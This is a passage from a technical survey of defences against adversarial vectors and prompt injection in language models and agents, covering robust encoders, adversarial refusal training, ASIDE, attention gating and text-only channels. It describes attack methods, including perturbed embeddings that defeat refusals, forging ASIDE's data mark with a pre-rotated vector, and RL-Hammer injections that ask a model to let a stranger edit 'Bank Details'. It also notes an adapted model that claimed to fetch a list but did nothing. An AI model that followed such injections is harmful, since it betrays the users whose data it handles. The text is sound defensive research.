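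Under an attack with a budget of 4, captions scored 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE. However, Schlarmann and colleagues had measured only 40.9 for FARE with the same version of LLaVA, photograph collection and budget. Their attack was probably much stronger, and Sim-CLIP's seven-point lead may not hold under a strong attack. A later comparison, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), found no clear advantage for Sim-CLIP. In one of its tests at a budget of 4, the two encoders scored 40.7 and 40.9. The best encoder, from the AdvXL family, scored 57.8 and also lost less on unaltered images.

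Other successors have smaller reported gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes DAFT, which beat FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions at a budget of 8. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on altered web images and their original texts. Averaged over 14 collections, one of its encoders correctly classified 56% of unaltered images and about 34% of images altered at a budget of 1. The test covered only classification, and a language model might depend on details that a classifier ignores.

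None of these results covers the attacks that misled commercial models in 2026, which used a budget of 16. Those attackers did not have the target's encoder, which made their task harder, so the results at smaller budgets do not show how well a robust encoder would resist them. A robust encoder also does not protect against vectors that enter the system after the encoder.

### Training a language model on perturbed vectors

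A developer can apply the same idea to refusals. Let e(x) be the embeddings of a harmful request x. The training looks for model weights θ that minimize

mean over x of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_θ(refusal | e(x) + δ)] + λ · L_ordinary(θ).

The inner optimization keeps the weights fixed and searches for the change δ that makes a refusal least likely. The outer optimization keeps δ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the refusal likely again. If δ lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.01, the loss rises from 0.1 to 4.6, and an update that restores the probability to 0.8 lowers the loss to 0.2. L_ordinary, weighted by λ, is the loss on normal conversations. Without this term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

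With ten inner steps, each update takes about eleven forward-backward passes instead of one. This requires a lot of compute, but far less than training against slower text attacks such as GCG. Soft prompts take so few steps to optimize that even a short inner search can produce a serious attack.

Similar training produced the stricter version of HandoffGuard, which corrects KV caches without changing the language model. It made the model refuse too many harmless requests and did not stop an attacker who trained against it.

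The budget is a more basic problem. Someone who sends vectors directly to a model does not have to stay within ε, and the random noise that defeated refusals was sometimes larger than the embeddings. Developers cannot simply raise ε to match. If a harmful request has the embedding (1, 0) and a harmless one has (0, 1), they are 1.41 apart. Once ε exceeds half that distance, some vectors lie within ε of both, and the model would have to learn both to refuse and to answer them. A server could instead reject vectors too far from every token embedding, so that training only has to cover the remaining region. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem does not rule this out, because the inputs it proves exist could all lie outside that region.

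### Marking data by rotation

Refusal training does not help against prompt injection when the injected request is harmless in itself, such as an instruction to send an e-mail. The model has to recognize that the instruction came from a document and not from the user. The application usually has this information, but an ordinary language model gives a word the same embedding wherever it came from.

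ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) present in *ASIDE*, gives each word two embeddings. The software looks up instructions in the token embedding table as usual. It looks up data in the same table and then rotates each vector by 90 degrees, one pair of numbers at a time:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

In two dimensions, suppose that "send" has the embedding (4, 2). When the word appears in an e-mail, a 90-degree rotation changes this to (−2, 4), which has the same length. If "mail" has the embedding (3, 3), the same rotation changes it to (−3, 3). The dot product of "send" and "mail" is 18 before and after rotation. The rotation therefore marks every word in the e-mail as data but preserves the relationships between the words, so the model can reuse much of what it has learned.

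The model still has to learn what the mark means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scored high if it followed the instruction only when it was in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over ordinary models with the same training, which used special tokens and a written explanation to separate instructions from data. A 90-degree rotation worked best of the eight angles tested.

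| Benchmark of indirect injections | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45% | 36% |

These attack success rates are averages over the six models. Results varied by model, and on the last benchmark Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE. The rotation seems to cause the improvement. When the researchers gave injected instructions their ordinary embeddings and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the model followed almost twice as many of them.

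The tests of ASIDE covered single exchanges. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that can use tools, and it did badly. It cut successful injections on one benchmark from 71.3% to 8.7%. But on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 63.2% to 9.5%, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. In one case the model said it was fetching a to-do list and then did nothing. The paper promotes a rival method, but three of its co-authors also worked on ASIDE, and the team tried several ways of training the model.

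ASIDE also assumes that the attacker supplies text. An attacker who could supply vectors as data could submit (2, −4), which the rotation would turn into (4, 2), the embedding of "send" as a trusted instruction. An attacker limited to text probably cannot do this, because the token embedding table is unlikely to contain a suitable row. A server that accepts embeddings would therefore have to restrict them to rotated rows of the table, which amounts to accepting only text.

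### Marks that act inside the model

The mark may fade as the vectors pass through a model's layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) adds the mark again at later layers. This reduced the success rate of gradient-based injections by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier defences.

Shilov and colleagues' own method, also called Heads of Security, changes how much attention the model gives to data. In each attention head, it multiplies a token's weight by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token's source. If an instruction and an injected command would otherwise get equal weight, gates of 1 and 0.01 give the instruction 99% of their combined attention. Each head learns its own gates, so some heads can block commands in a document while others still process its contents. Closing the gates equally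 in every head also reduced successful injections, but the model completed fewer tasks.

The researchers tested the gates with RL-Hammer, an attack that trains a language model to write injections for a particular target. The best attacker succeeded in 97% of cases on GPT-OSS-20B, 85% after fine-tuning with a defence called SecAlign, and 10% with the gates. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. But an attacker with the model's weights and a large amount of computing power found a working injection for 90% of test cases on GPT-OSS-20B despite the gates, compared with 95% without them. The gates made this attack take about three times as much computation.

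Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, report even lower rates for a model that gives less attention to untrusted text at every layer. Injections succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% without a defence, and GCG's success rate fell from 50.7% to 1.4%. However, they built their training examples by inserting an injection into a harmless document and labelling only the injection as untrusted. A real application would receive a web page without the injection marked, so it would have to label the whole page as untrusted. The model would then pay less attention to the material the user had asked about.

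### The argument that instructions and data are inseparable

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no amount of training can guarantee perfect protection from prompt injection in an ordinary language model. They define perfect protection as untrusted texts with the same meaning always leading to the same decisions about refusals, tool use and similar actions, however an attacker words or encodes them.

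The argument assumes that instructions and data pass through the same layers, that no fixed mechanism keeps them apart, and that the decisions come from those shared layers.

1. The model cannot always tell where a vector came from. If instructions and data are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of vector. TV is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time.
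2. Untrusted text influences the decisions through attention. It has to, or the model could not use the text at all.
3. A text has practically unlimited rewordings and encodings, while training covers only a finite number. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The last step supports only the conclusion that training examples alone cannot prove a model safe. Pant and colleagues conclude that some input must make the model fail, which does not follow. A program tested on a thousand sums may still add every other pair of numbers correctly, even though the tests do not prove it. The first step also relies on an unproven assumption. A word has the same embedding in an instruction and in a document, but its vectors in deeper layers also depend on its position and context, and the paper assumes that vectors from instructions and documents still overlap there.

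Pant and colleagues write that their theorem does not apply to ASIDE because an attacker cannot forge its mark by typing. This is true of the theorem's first step, which assumes that the source is hard to recognize. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data using the model's internal vectors, and with ASIDE the classifiers were perfectly accurate from the first layer. But the other steps still apply, because nothing in ASIDE enforces the separation. Data and instructions pass through the same attention layers after the rotation, and only finite training teaches the model not to obey a rotated command. On GPT-OSS-20B, 8.7% of injections succeeded, which shows that a model can have a reliable mark and still follow injected commands.

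A program outside the model can enforce a security policy for some decisions. CaMeL, for example, checks tool calls against such a policy even if an injection has misled the model. Shilov and colleagues point out that CaMeL cannot stop an injection that changes only the text of an answer, such as by biasing a summary.

### Passing text or codes instead of vectors

The most restrictive option is to send only text between components, instead of vectors. A captioning model could describe a picture, and the language model would receive only the caption. LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens for one picture hold about 38 million bits at 16 bits per number, while a caption of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds about 750 bits. This removes almost all of an attacker's room for manipulation, but the language model also loses every detail the caption omits and cannot go back to the picture when the user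 asks a new question.

In the experiments with KV caches, agents that exchanged only written summaries or statements gave fewer correct answers than agents that shared caches. Passing the original text avoids losing information but takes more computation, which is why systems such as xRAG compress it.

Codes from a fixed list are a compromise between captions and unrestricted vectors. An image could become 1,024 codes, each from a list of 8,192, or about 13,300 bits in total. This keeps more of the picture than a caption does and rules out all vectors that are not on the list. But there are far too many possible sequences to test, and a text filter cannot read the codes. In the tests on Chameleon, this kind of rounding also did not stop attackers who planned for it.

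A server that accepts prompt embeddings can do the equivalent by replacing each vector with the nearest row of the token embedding table. An attacker would then be limited to ordinary tokens, which were only slightly less effective on average than soft prompts in the tests by Dubey and colleagues, but a filter or a person could read the input.

Readable text can still carry an attack. If a photograph contains a sign with instructions for the model, an accurate caption may repeat them. If someone has altered the photograph to mislead the captioning model's encoder, the caption will be false but look normal. RL-Hammer's injections were also plain English. One asked the model repeatedly, in slightly different words, to let a stranger edit a note called "Bank Details" and to include the result in its reply. The benchmark's standard injections never worked on GPT-OSS-20B at the same reasoning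 setting, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the model safe.

A narrower text channel gives more protection. If a component may return only a date, a price or one of five categories, and a program checks the format, an injected sentence cannot get through, although a false price can. This approach suits tasks whose possible answers the developer can list in advance.
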